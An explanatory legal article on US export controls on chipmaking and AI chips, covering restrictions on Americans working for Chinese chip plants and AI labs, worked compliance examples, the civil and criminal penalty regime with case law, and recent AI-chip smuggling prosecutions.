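Paragraph (c)(2) fills a gap in the controls on chipmaking. Section 744.23 restricts sending items that are subject to the EAR to advanced chip plants in China, but it doesn't cover the Japanese etching machine. Paragraph (c)(2) therefore applies only to items *not* subject to the EAR, and only when a US person is involved. It covers three groups of items going to or within Macau or a D:5 country:

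- anything the person knows a company headquartered there will use to develop or produce chips at a plant that makes advanced chips
- chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology for such a company's chip plant, if the person doesn't know whether the plant makes advanced chips
- certain advanced chipmaking machines, with some related software and technology, whoever uses them and whatever for

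"Advanced" chips include logic chips that have non-planar transistors or are made with 16/14-nanometer technology or better, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and some DRAM (the working memory in computers).

A US person needs a license to authorize a delivery of these items, carry it out, or service the items afterward, including installation, maintenance and repair. Paragraph (c)(2) doesn't list employment itself, so it doesn't stop an American from working as a recruiter or bookkeeper at SMIC. Paragraph (b) would stop her if she knew that her work might help a missile program.

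No License Exceptions are available for this work. BIS generally presumes that it will deny an application involving Macau, a D:5 country or a company headquartered in either. It reviews some applications case by case, including those where an unrestricted item can do the same job.

### The departures of October 2022

BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and the limits on US persons took effect five days later. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its US staff to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. According to the Financial Times, Yangtze Memory also asked American employees in key technical positions to leave.

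The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Contrary to a widely shared Twitter post, American executives and engineers in Chinese chipmaking did not all resign overnight. Gerald Yin, for example, a US citizen who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed on as its chairman.

Some of the disruption came from uncertainty about what BIS had restricted. BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) appeared on October 28, more than two weeks after the limits took effect. National Law Review reproduces BIS's answer that the rule covered only authorizing, delivering and servicing items. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) reports that the rule didn't apply to administrative or clerical work, such as arranging a shipment that someone else had already approved, unless there was evidence of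 a violation by the US person. JD Supra's *Just the Facts* says this would have been useful to know when the rule came out.

A year later, after some people had left their jobs, BIS (2023) expressed regret that companies might have stopped work the rule didn't restrict.

### What BIS changed in 2023

In October 2023, BIS reduced paragraph (c)(2) from nine overlapping subparagraphs to three and added several exclusions. Under the main exclusion, the paragraph no longer applies to work that individuals do for a company headquartered in the United States or in a country in Group A:5 or A:6, groups that include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exclusion does not cover work for a company that is majority-owned by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

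BIS wanted to avoid discouraging companies in allied countries from hiring Americans, and it reasoned that the allies had their own controls or might adopt them. But the exclusion depends on where the company is headquartered, not on whether that country's government has restricted the same work. Since the United Arab Emirates joined Group A:5 in July 2026, Americans who work for Emirati companies appear to qualify too, while those who work for Malaysian companies don't.

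The exclusion covers only individuals. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a license to deliver a foreign-made machine covered by paragraph (c)(2), even though the employee who approves the delivery doesn't. A Dutch toolmaker isn't a US person, so neither the company nor its American employee needs a license under that paragraph.

BIS also excluded assembly, testing and packaging that don't change the chip's technology level. It later amended the regulation to include the clerical exclusion.

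Executives at other companies are in a more difficult position. BIS said that management oversight by an American would need a license if it involved decisions to make restricted shipments. It suggested that US persons could exclude themselves from such work, but warned that limiting the information an executive would normally receive could be a violation if the purpose was to avoid the license requirement. An American vice president can therefore openly hand over responsibility for sales to advanced Chinese plants, but could be in violation if she keeps running those sales and has her staff leave the customers' names out of her reports to avoid needing a license.

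### Repairing a machine at a Chinese plant

The Japanese etching machine shows how much depends on the employer. Here is whether an American engineer needs a license under paragraph (c)(2) to repair it at a Chinese company's plant in Shanghai:

| What the engineer knows about the plant | She works for the Chinese company | She works for a Dutch toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| It makes advanced chips | License needed | No license needed |
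| It makes only older kinds of chip | No license needed | No license needed |
| She doesn't know which kind it makes | License needed | No license needed |

If the Chinese company employs her and the plant makes advanced chips, she needs a license for the repair, and BIS would probably refuse it. This is true even if she works only on the older production line in the same building, because BIS looks at whether the facility makes any advanced chips, and it uses "facility" to mean the building.

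At a plant that makes only older chips, she can repair even the advanced machines in the third group. She would still need a license to approve the delivery of one to that plant, because BIS's exclusion for such plants covers only servicing.

She needs a license even if she knows that the plant makes chips but can't tell how advanced they are, because etching machines are chipmaking equipment. BIS expects her to check public information, market data, the machine's capabilities and the customer's statements about how it will use the machine. She can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion about a particular plant.

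Under the exclusion for allied companies, she could move to the Dutch toolmaker and return to make the same repair the next day. The exclusion covers only her work for allied companies. In BIS's example, a freelancer who works for both an allied company and one headquartered elsewhere is exempt only when working for the allied company.

Other rules can still stop her at the Dutch company. The Netherlands has its own export controls on chipmaking equipment, and any American spare parts or repair manuals she brings are subject to the EAR. If the machine were American, paragraph (c)(2) wouldn't apply to the repair, but § 744.23 could require a license for the parts and technology.

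### Designing GPUs for a Chinese company

A green-card holder can generally work as a GPU designer in Shanghai without a license under § 744.6. Paragraph (c)(2) covers development as well as production, but only at a facility that also produces advanced chips. BIS explained in 2023 that it excluded sites where engineers only design chips because it didn't want to cover consumer products such as smartphone chips. That reasoning doesn't fit AI chips very well, but the exclusion doesn't distinguish them from consumer chips.

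A US person who designs chips may need a license once a design is ready to manufacture. The design files contain technology the foundry uses to make the chip, and technology counts as an "item" under the EAR. If the designer sends the files to an advanced SMIC plant, or approves sending them, she appears to be delivering or authorizing an item for use in chip production there, and would need a license. A colleague who isn't a US person could approve and send them instead. Paragraph (c)(2) doesn't apply if the company uses TSMC in Taiwan, because TSMC isn't headquartered in a D:5 country. TSMC still has to follow the foundry rules.

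BIS also cautions that anyone who acquired technology in the United States may later need a license to release it to Chinese nationals. She can use her general engineering skills, but she can't describe a former employer's controlled circuit designs to her new team without authorization.

Working from California would make her job much harder to do legally, because emailing her unpublished designs to Shanghai would then be an export.

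Testing the finished GPU could be a problem even in Shanghai if the chip exceeds the 3A090 limits, because BIS would presume an earlier violation, as it does for Huawei's Ascend processors. The Treasury Department's separate outbound investment rules concern investment in such a company.

### Training AI models for Chinese customers

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement on training AI models. The statement lists three activities that might need a license (BIS, 2025). Two concern supplying chips or changing their use. The other applies to a US person who provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, with knowledge that it may help train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

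That applies only when there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, a condition set out in the sentence that introduces the list. Without it, almost every American at a Chinese AI lab would be covered. The condition is easy to miss. CM Trade Law, Crowell & Moring's blog, includes it in its full account of the statement but leaves it out of its opening summary.

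The statement also doesn't create a new prohibition. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that the guidance documents BIS issued that day are "not official rules." In the statement, BIS mainly explains how it could apply the existing limits to AI. BIS also warns that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses.

An American researcher can join an AI lab in Beijing and work on its chatbot without a license under § 744.6 if she has no knowledge of a link to weapons or military intelligence. If her manager assigns her to a model for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, she needs a license and will probably not get one. Training the model would count as support, and so would writing the software that runs the finished model for the bureau.

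Most real cases would fall between these two. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. An American researcher at DeepSeek who read the report would have good reason to ask questions. It's much less clear that she would "know" of a restricted use, because the official's phrase was broader than BIS's definition of military intelligence, and a general-purpose model has many customers. BIS itself says that access to advanced chips for training has the "potential" to enable these uses, which is a weaker claim than saying there is a high probability that a particular model will serve one.

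Other controls could affect her work even if § 744.6 doesn't. If she knows that the lab is training on smuggled Nvidia chips, General Prohibition 10 applies to her as it does to her Chinese colleagues. If the lab is on the Entity List, like the Chinese AI company Zhipu, she can still take a job there, but she would generally need a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, including unpublished code she wrote in the United States.

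### The 2024 proposals

In July 2024, BIS proposed two rules that would have extended paragraph (b) well beyond military intelligence. US persons would have needed a license to support several more kinds of user:

- ordinary military forces in Macau and the D:5 countries
- companies and other organizations there whose work supports military uses
- civilian as well as military intelligence agencies, in a larger group of countries
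- police and other security agencies in D:5 and Group E countries

Congress had already widened BIS's authority over US persons' activities in December 2022, extending it from foreign military-intelligence services to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general.

BIS hadn't put the proposals into effect by August 2026. Paragraph (b)(5) still covered only military intelligence, and BIS had last amended § 744.6 in January 2025. The summaries of the November 2026 rule don't mention the proposals, which impose no obligations unless BIS adopts them.

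The proposals would make a large difference to the researcher in Beijing. At present, paragraph (b) doesn't bar her from building a logistics model for an ordinary Chinese army unit or a translation system for the Ministry of State Security, as long as the work doesn't contribute to a listed weapons project. (The State Department's rules on defense services might apply to the army work.) Under the proposals, she could have needed a BIS license for either job. The proposals could also have affected Americans at companies that sell mainly to civilians but do some military work, as many large Chinese technology firms do.

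### Lost jobs and unclear terms

The objection about livelihoods is strongest for 2022, when an engineer who had built a career at a Chinese plant had five days to find out whether her job was still legal. A year later, BIS gave toolmakers from the United States and allied countries about two years, until the end of 2025, to find new suppliers for certain parts or obtain licenses. It's hard to see why workers got so much less time to change jobs.

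The burden also falls on a fairly small group. Many of the Americans in senior positions at Chinese chip companies were born in China and became US citizens during careers in Silicon Valley. Some had little prospect of an equivalent job elsewhere. One way to avoid the restrictions was to give up US citizenship, and by April 2025 AMEC's annual report listed Gerald Yin's nationality as Chinese.

In BIS's favor, the United States has long limited what its citizens may do for foreign weapons programs, and most jobs at Chinese technology companies remain open to them. An engineer who keeps advanced machines running contributes a great deal to a plant, perhaps more than another shipment of parts would. If the aim is to slow the plant down, controlling only parts leaves a gap. This justifies some limit on servicing, but not the short notice.

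The 2023 changes answered part of the complaint about vagueness. For chip plants, the regulation now lists three kinds of conduct that a US person can check. But it can still be hard to find out whether a plant makes advanced chips. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of covered plants, arguing that exporters were spending countless hours on research and could reach different conclusions about the same customer. BIS said it would add companies to the Entity List where possible but that the list wouldn't be complete. A large toolmaker can pay for market research on its customers, but an engineer working alone will probably have to turn down work that may be legal.

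Paragraph (b) is vaguer. BIS said in 2023 that "facilitating" a shipment means making it easier by helping to bring it about, and that this doesn't include clerical work or legal advice. But the regulation's clerical exclusion applies only to paragraph (c)(2), and "any employment" that may assist a weapons project is support under paragraph (b). A clerk at a missile factory could therefore be providing support through employment, even if the clerical work doesn't count as facilitating a shipment. This matters more when the employer makes a general-purpose AI model than when it obviously makes missiles.

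The legal basis for the chip-plant limits is also open to question. The Export Control Reform Act lists the foreign projects for which BIS may restrict US persons' activities, and chipmaking isn't among them. BIS instead relied on its power to notify US persons that an activity "could involve" support for a listed use, and declared that work for advanced chip plants could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. One commenter pointed out that no ally had told its citizens anything similar.

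BIS has a reasonable argument that weapons designers need supercomputers and that supercomputers need advanced chips. But phones and cars use the same chips, and the license requirement applies even if the engineer knows that a plant makes chips only for phones and cars. If "could involve" is enough to justify that requirement, it's hard to name an advanced industry that BIS couldn't add. The authority that Congress granted in December 2022 over support for foreign militaries might be a better fit, but the August 2026 text still bases paragraph (c)(2) on weapons of mass destruction.

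## What are the penalties, and can someone be punished without knowing?

Suppose a clerk at the Texas company picks the wrong product code, and a $300,000 server full of H100s goes to an independent Malaysian telecom company without the license it needs. Nobody at the Texas company knows the shipment is illegal. BIS can still fine the company, but prosecutors can't win a criminal conviction, because that requires willfulness.

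Both rules come from the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, which has one list of unlawful acts but separate conditions for criminal and civil punishment.

### Criminal penalties

A person who willfully commits one of these acts faces a fine of up to $1 million. An individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. These limits apply to each violation, so a smuggler convicted over five shipments could in theory face a much longer sentence. A convicted person also forfeits the proceeds, any property used in the crime, and the exported items.

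Congress didn't define "willfully" in this statute. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a license, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. Courts have generally taken the same approach to export crimes. A dealer who relabels H100 servers as ordinary computers can therefore be convicted even if he had never heard of 3A090. The false labels are good evidence that he knew he was breaking some law.

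In the statute, Congress put "willfully" before committing, attempting and conspiring, but not before "aids and abets." The omission probably makes little difference, because criminal law ordinarily requires an accomplice to intend to help with the crime.

### Civil penalties

Congress did not generally require willfulness or knowledge for civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary may fine a violator, revoke its licenses or bar it from exporting, but must first offer a hearing before an administrative law judge in the executive branch.

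The maximum fine for each violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was $300,000 in the 2018 Act and is now $374,474, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It normally rises every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 figures because a government shutdown had stopped the Labor Department from producing the price data for the calculation.

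For the $300,000 server, the maximum fine is $600,000, twice the sale's value. For any sale worth less than $187,237, the fixed maximum of $374,474 is higher than twice the value, so even a $10,000 order of gaming cards could bring a fine of up to $374,474.

One shipment can also involve several violations. If the Texas company misclassifies the server, it may export it without a required license and also file two false statements with the government, one giving the wrong ECCN and one claiming that no license is required. With a limit of $600,000 per violation, the theoretical maximum penalty is $1.8 million. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction if the company settles before formal charges, but it can charge all three if the company contests the case, which gives the company a strong reason to settle.

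Some civil violations do require a particular state of mind:

| Unlawful act | State of mind in the statute |
|---|---|
| Doing something the EAR prohibit, such as exporting without a required license | None stated |
| Causing, aiding or permitting someone else's violation | None stated |
| Making a false or misleading statement to the government | None stated |
| Failing to keep records or file reports | None stated |
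| Selling, moving, financing or servicing an item involved in a violation | Knowledge of the violation |
| Acting to evade the rules | Intent to evade |

### How courts came to accept strict liability

In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered whether the Commerce Department could fine a company for an honest mistake. In 1985, Iran Air ordered three American-made signal generators, devices for testing equipment such as aircraft radios, from a German supplier that got them through a Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the supplier's related companies carried a warning that US law prohibited sending the goods beyond Germany, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. Iran Air flew the generators to Iran without a license.

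An administrative law judge dismissed the case because nobody had shown that Iran Air knew it was violating the law. The head of the export agency overruled the judge, imposed the maximum fine, which was then $100,000, and suspended Iran Air's export privileges.

The appeals court agreed that the department didn't have to prove knowledge. In 1980, the department had deleted "knowingly" from its regulation on causing violations, and the court found that the statute allowed this. But it threw out the penalty because the agency had given no reason for imposing the maximum for what the administrative judge considered an inadvertent violation.

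The court in *Iran Air* reached the first conclusion partly by deferring to the agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, but said that earlier decisions based on it remain precedents. *Iran Air* also concerned an older export statute.

The main case under the 2018 Act is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle 53 charges of helping customers send aircraft parts and equipment to listed organizations in France and Pakistan. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software missed recipients whose names didn't exactly match an Entity List entry, even when the addresses were nearly identical. FedEx then sued, arguing that a carrier shouldn't be liable for aiding a violation it didn't know about.

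The court rejected this mainly because of the statute's wording. Congress required willfulness for crimes, and knowledge or intent for certain other violations, but did not require either for aiding and abetting. In 2018 Congress also kept the existing regulations in force, including one that BIS had long treated as imposing strict liability. The judges also gave weight to the executive branch's role in national security. They rejected FedEx's fair-notice complaint because, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported, BIS had already charged the company twice under the same interpretation.

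Because Congress exempted BIS from ordinary judicial review, FedEx had to show that the agency had plainly defied the statute. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass." It decided only that strict liability wasn't a blatant misreading of the statute, not that it was the best reading.

Carriers and other middlemen can cite a later case in their defense. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine against Amazon, whose warehouses had handled illegally imported plant and animal products for foreign sellers. The court said that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation. The case arose under different statutes, so it doesn't overrule the FedEx decision. It would also do little to help the Texas company, because that company shipped its own server.

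### When not knowing is a defense

Under strict liability, BIS doesn't have to prove that an exporter knew about a violation. But some license requirements apply only if the exporter knows a particular fact, and an exporter who doesn't know it hasn't violated them.

The requirement for sending a 4A090 server to an independent Malaysian company depends on the item, the destination and where the recipient is headquartered. The clerk's mistake changes none of these. The requirement in § 744.24, by contrast, depends on what the seller knows about the data center's customers.

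Here is how the difference affects the Texas company's sales in Malaysia:

| What happened | Civil violation? | Crime? |
|---|---|---|
| It misclassified a server and shipped it to an independent telecom company without a license | Yes | No |
| It sold to an American-owned data center that concealed its Beijing customer behind detailed, plausible records | Probably not | No |
| It sold to an American-owned data center that refused to describe its customers | Yes, unless it resolved the problem before shipping or the facts showed no restricted use | Only with proof of willfulness |
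| It knew that the data center served a large Beijing customer but had never heard of § 744.24 | Yes | No, unless it knew that the sale was illegal |
| It knew about both the customer and the rule, and shipped anyway | Yes | Yes |

In the fourth case, an exporter who knows the relevant facts can violate the rule without knowing that the rule exists. The EAR's definition of knowledge concerns a "circumstance," such as who the data center's customers are.

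Diversion by the buyer is harder to classify. Say the Texas company sends a server to a German firm, which needs no license, and the firm secretly resells it to a military laboratory in China. The German firm has made an unlicensed reexport. The Texas company didn't knowingly export anything to China, but BIS could argue that it "caused" the reexport, since *Iran Air* allows strict liability for causing a violation. That would be a very broad reading of the word if the sale looked normal. In *Iran Air*, the government's lawyer knew of no proceeding against the companies that had supplied the generators.

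### Red flags and willful blindness

Most disputes about knowledge concern sellers who had reason to be suspicious. BIS's general list of red flags includes an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed, wants a product without knowing how it works, or turns down routine installation and training. In May 2025 guidance on AI chips, BIS added red flags specific to data centers, such as a customer who can't confirm that the site has enough power and cooling.

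Whether the delivery address has enough power is easy to check. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 64 servers need roughly 640 kilowatts, plus cooling. If the address is a small office, the servers are almost certainly going somewhere else.

A red flag doesn't by itself prove knowledge, because the buyer may have a good explanation. For instance, the buyer may show that the office only handles imports and supply a lease and electricity contract for a real data center. The seller should keep those documents, because it may have to show years later why it believed the explanation.

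In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The EAR's definition is somewhat broader, because BIS can also infer awareness from a conscious disregard of facts the person already had. For example, BIS could infer awareness if a salesman received an email naming a Chinese end user and simply processed the order, even if he took no steps to avoid the truth.

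Ordinary carelessness may not count as knowledge under the EAR. A seller who missed a warning that a more careful seller would have noticed may not have been aware of a high probability that something was wrong. BIS could argue otherwise because the EAR treat "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, but the definition still refers to awareness.

Judges can infer a lot from the circumstances. In a Treasury sanctions case about goods shipped through Dubai, the D.C. Circuit ruled that having "reason to know" the goods would end up in Iran was enough for a violation, even without proof that they arrived, according to Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* (2017). The decision applied Treasury's rules, not the EAR, but it suggests that an agency may need little direct evidence.

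### How BIS sets a penalty

BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* lists the possible responses when BIS finds a violation. The Office of Export Enforcement can close the case with no action, send a warning letter, seek a settlement with or without a fine, or refer the matter to the Justice Department.

For a fine, the office begins with a base amount that depends on two facts: whether the company reported the violation itself, and whether the case is "egregious," meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. These are the base amounts for the $300,000 server:

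| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | Up to $150,000 (half the transaction value) | Up to $300,000 (half the statutory maximum) |
| BIS found out another way | Up to $300,000 (the transaction value) | Up to $600,000 (the statutory maximum) |

Whether a violation is egregious makes a far larger difference when the sale is small. On a $10,000 order, the base penalty for an undisclosed violation is up to $10,000 if it isn't egregious and up to $374,474 if it is.

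The office's director decides whether a case is egregious, mainly by considering willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the purposes of the controls. The office then raises or lowers the base amount for the circumstances:

- **Aggravating:** willful or reckless conduct, concealment, managers' involvement, harm to national security, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation.
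- **Mitigating:** prompt correction, exceptional cooperation, and evidence that BIS would probably have approved a license.
- **Either way:** the company's size and experience, its past record, and the quality of its compliance program.

The same mistake can lead to different fines depending on whether BIS would probably have approved a license. If the company had sent the B200 server to Saudi Arabia, it could point to BIS's presumption of approval. If it had sent the server to Beijing, BIS would have presumed denial, so the company would lose that argument and probably face a finding of greater harm.

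The current penalty guidelines took effect on September 16, 2024 (BIS, 2024), and the August 2026 text lists no later amendment. Under the previous guidelines, the base penalty for a $300,000 sale that wasn't egregious would have been $125,000 if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it didn't. The revision raised both figures but made them upper limits, and it removed the fixed percentage reductions for mitigating factors. BIS can now set higher or lower penalties than before, and companies find them harder to predict.

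BIS also seems to have left an error in the text. When it made nondisclosure the fourth factor, it moved a company's individual characteristics to fifth, but the passage on egregious cases still calls "individual characteristics" the fourth. A company might cite this discrepancy when disputing whether its nondisclosure makes a case egregious.

### One server, several outcomes

The clerk's mistake could lead to almost any of these responses, depending on what the company did before and afterward.

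Suppose an internal audit finds the error within a month, and the company reports it, corrects the product code and checks its other shipments. According to the BIS guidelines, many violations are isolated good-faith mistakes or simple carelessness, and the office can often close such cases with a no-action or warning letter. The company would therefore have a good chance of paying no fine.

Now suppose the company still reports the violation but had no training program and had ignored two earlier warnings from its shipping agent. The office might seek a fine of up to the $150,000 base, adjusted for the circumstances. If the violation isn't egregious and did no serious harm to national security, the office could instead settle without a fine. The company would accept a suspended export ban and conditions such as training, and BIS could enforce the ban if the company broke the terms.

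If BIS discovers the shipment first, the base penalty can rise to $300,000 for the same mistake. If a manager found the error and told staff to delete the emails about it, BIS could treat the case as egregious and set the base as high as $600,000. The original shipment still wouldn't be a crime, because nobody acted willfully at the time. But destroying the evidence could be obstruction of justice, and shipping a second server after learning of the error could be a willful export violation.

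### Reporting a violation

A voluntary self-disclosure to BIS halves the upper limit of the base penalty, but a company generally loses this reduction if a government agency has already learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an investigation. A whistleblower or customs inspector could report the violation before the company finishes its own inquiry, so companies usually send a short notice first. They then have 180 days to send the full account, unless BIS allows more time.

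Since the 2024 revision, a company can report minor or technical violations in a short form and combine several in one quarterly submission. BIS aims to resolve these within 60 days. Significant violations still need a full account, and a company that is unsure whether a violation is significant should treat it as significant.

A company generally has no separate duty to report its own past violation, but deliberately withholding a significant one is now an aggravating factor. Once the Texas company knows that it shipped the server illegally, it also can't repair the machine or provide software updates without BIS's permission, even under its Malaysian customer's warranty.

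Disclosure also carries a risk, because it doesn't protect the company from criminal prosecution. If the facts suggest the violation was willful, the company's lawyers will usually consider a separate disclosure to the Justice Department.

### GlobalFoundries' data-entry error

GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, made a mistake much like the clerk's. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty for sending 74 shipments of chip wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor in China without a license. BIS had put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List in December 2020, along with its affiliate SMIC. The shipments ran from February 2021 to October 2022.

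SJ Semiconductor packaged the wafers for the GlobalFoundries customer that had ordered them. Because of a data-entry error from before the listing, GlobalFoundries' system didn't identify SJ Semiconductor as a party to the transactions, so the screening software never checked its name. GlobalFoundries found and reported the problem.

GlobalFoundries would have had little chance of defending itself by pointing to the word "knowingly" in the EAR's general prohibition on forbidden end users. The section that applies the Entity List requires a license when a listed company is a party to the transaction, with no condition about knowledge. GlobalFoundries' staff also evidently knew where they were sending the wafers, but they missed the recipient's listing, which BIS had published.

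If the case wasn't egregious, the base penalty for a disclosed violation was up to half the value of the shipments, or $8.55 million. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000, about 6% of that amount and less than 2% of the statutory maximum, which was at least $34.2 million. This supports BIS's claim that it scales penalties to fault. But the fine was still significant, given that the company had a screening system, made one bad entry and reported the violation itself.

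Lambda Research, a small American software company, paid four times as much in October 2026. Its $2 million settlement covered 66 alleged violations, some involving software updates that remained available to a customer after BIS listed that customer, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Lambda had no written export procedures or trained staff, and BIS counted this against it. Lambda's customers included a Huawei subsidiary, so the lack of a compliance program may not explain the whole difference in the amounts paid. But companies can reasonably infer from the two cases that BIS treats a failure in a compliance program more leniently than the absence of one.

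### Losing export privileges

For some companies, a denial order is much worse than a fine. The order bars a person from taking part "in any way" in the transactions it covers, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS can limit an order to certain products or destinations, but the standard version covers everything subject to the EAR. The Texas company could still sell servers within the United States, but it couldn't export them or help anyone else do so.

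Under the order, other companies also may not export items subject to the EAR from the United States to the denied company or help it obtain them. A Malaysian data center under such an order could lose access to new Nvidia chips and to authorized repairs for the ones it has.

BIS is more likely to seek a denial order after repeated violations than after one mistake. It can also issue a temporary denial order to stop a violation it thinks is imminent. After certain criminal convictions, including for smuggling or lying to federal officials, BIS can deny someone's export privileges for up to ten years and extend the ban to related companies. A firm that hires a convicted smuggler as an executive, or sells him a controlling share, could therefore be banned without violating the rules itself.

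### Buying a company that broke the rules

A company can also take on liability by buying another business. If it buys the shares, the acquired business remains liable for its past violations and the buyer bears the cost. Buying only the assets doesn't reliably avoid this. In 2002, an administrative law judge let a case proceed against the chemical company Sigma-Aldrich over exports by a business whose assets it had bought, because Sigma-Aldrich had substantially continued that business. Sigma-Aldrich settled for $1.76 million.

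Under the BIS guidelines, if a company buys another business and takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose violations that business committed before the purchase, BIS typically won't count them as part of the buyer's record when it settles a different case with the buyer. This doesn't cancel the penalty for the earlier violations.

The buyer also can't claim ignorance once it has read the acquired company's files. Suppose the Texas company buys a server repair business and learns from its files that half of the business's customers in one country are using smuggled machines. If the Texas company keeps servicing those machines, it commits new, knowing violations of its own. It should still read the files, because deliberately avoiding them could count as willful blindness, and inherited liability for old exports doesn't depend on what the buyer knew.

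### Is strict liability fair?

The moral objection is that penalties should require blame, and a company can violate the EAR despite taking reasonable care. The complexity of the chip rules makes this a practical concern. In November 2026, BIS extended its license requirements to five more countries with immediate effect, and a small exporter may not have a lawyer who reads new regulations that quickly. The government may also be giving companies less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties rise, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes BIS as engaging less with industry.

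The court in the FedEx case gave the traditional justification for penalties without proof of knowledge, which comes from a 1943 Supreme Court decision about mislabeled drugs. Someone has to bear the risk of mistakes, and lawmakers may reasonably place it on those who at least have the opportunity to learn the rules. An exporter chooses what to sell and where to send it. If BIS had to prove knowledge in every case, a company that never screened its customers would be safer from penalties than one that screened them and missed a warning.

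BIS's defenders add that most companies that make minor mistakes never pay a fine. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* lists 455 warning letters and 53 completed administrative cases in fiscal year 2025, or more than eight letters for each case. These totals don't show how many of the 53 companies were merely careless, but they suggest BIS usually stops at a warning.

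The case for strict liability is convincing for classification and Entity List screening, because the exporter has the product specifications and BIS publishes the list. The EAR generally require knowledge on the exporter's part when a violation depends on facts that only the buyer has, such as who rents its chips. That division is sensible, but it works less well for carriers. FedEx handled about 15 million packages a day and usually had to rely on what its customers told it, yet BIS treats its liability for aiding a violation as strict too.

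Adjusting the penalty also can't fully answer the objection of a company that knew all the facts but couldn't have known what the law meant, a problem that BIS's retroactive reading of § 744.23(a)(3) raises. The guidelines allow a lower fine for lack of prior notice, but they don't entitle companies to any particular treatment or limit what BIS may seek if a case goes to a hearing. Iran Air got its unexplained maximum fine thrown out through an appeal that the old statute provided, but a company fined today might have to meet the much harder test that FedEx failed.

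Bills in Congress, including the Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, would raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. A separate House bill would extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has argued that current fines are too low.

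Higher maximum penalties make sense for companies that treat fines as a business expense. But the Senate bill makes no exception for honest mistakes, so the maximum for the clerk's $300,000 server would also double, to $1.2 million.

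## How have the rules been enforced?

Prosecutors have brought their AI-chip cases against people accused of lying about where hardware was going. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Large companies have mostly reached settlements instead. The largest recent settlements concern chip-design tools, chipmaking machines and hard drives, not AI chips.

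### The smuggling prosecutions

These are five of the main cases. Except where a defendant has pleaded guilty, the details are allegations.

| Case | Hardware | Amount | Main charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | Smuggling, unlawful exports, conspiracy | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two others charged |
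| New York, March 2026 | Servers with B200s, H100s and H200s | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it diverted | Conspiracy to violate export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Northern California, March 2026 | 750 servers ordered, 600 with controlled chips | About $170 million | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export law | Three people charged |
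| Los Angeles, October 2026 | Servers with Nvidia chips | More than $300 million | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | One man charged |

In the Texas case, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

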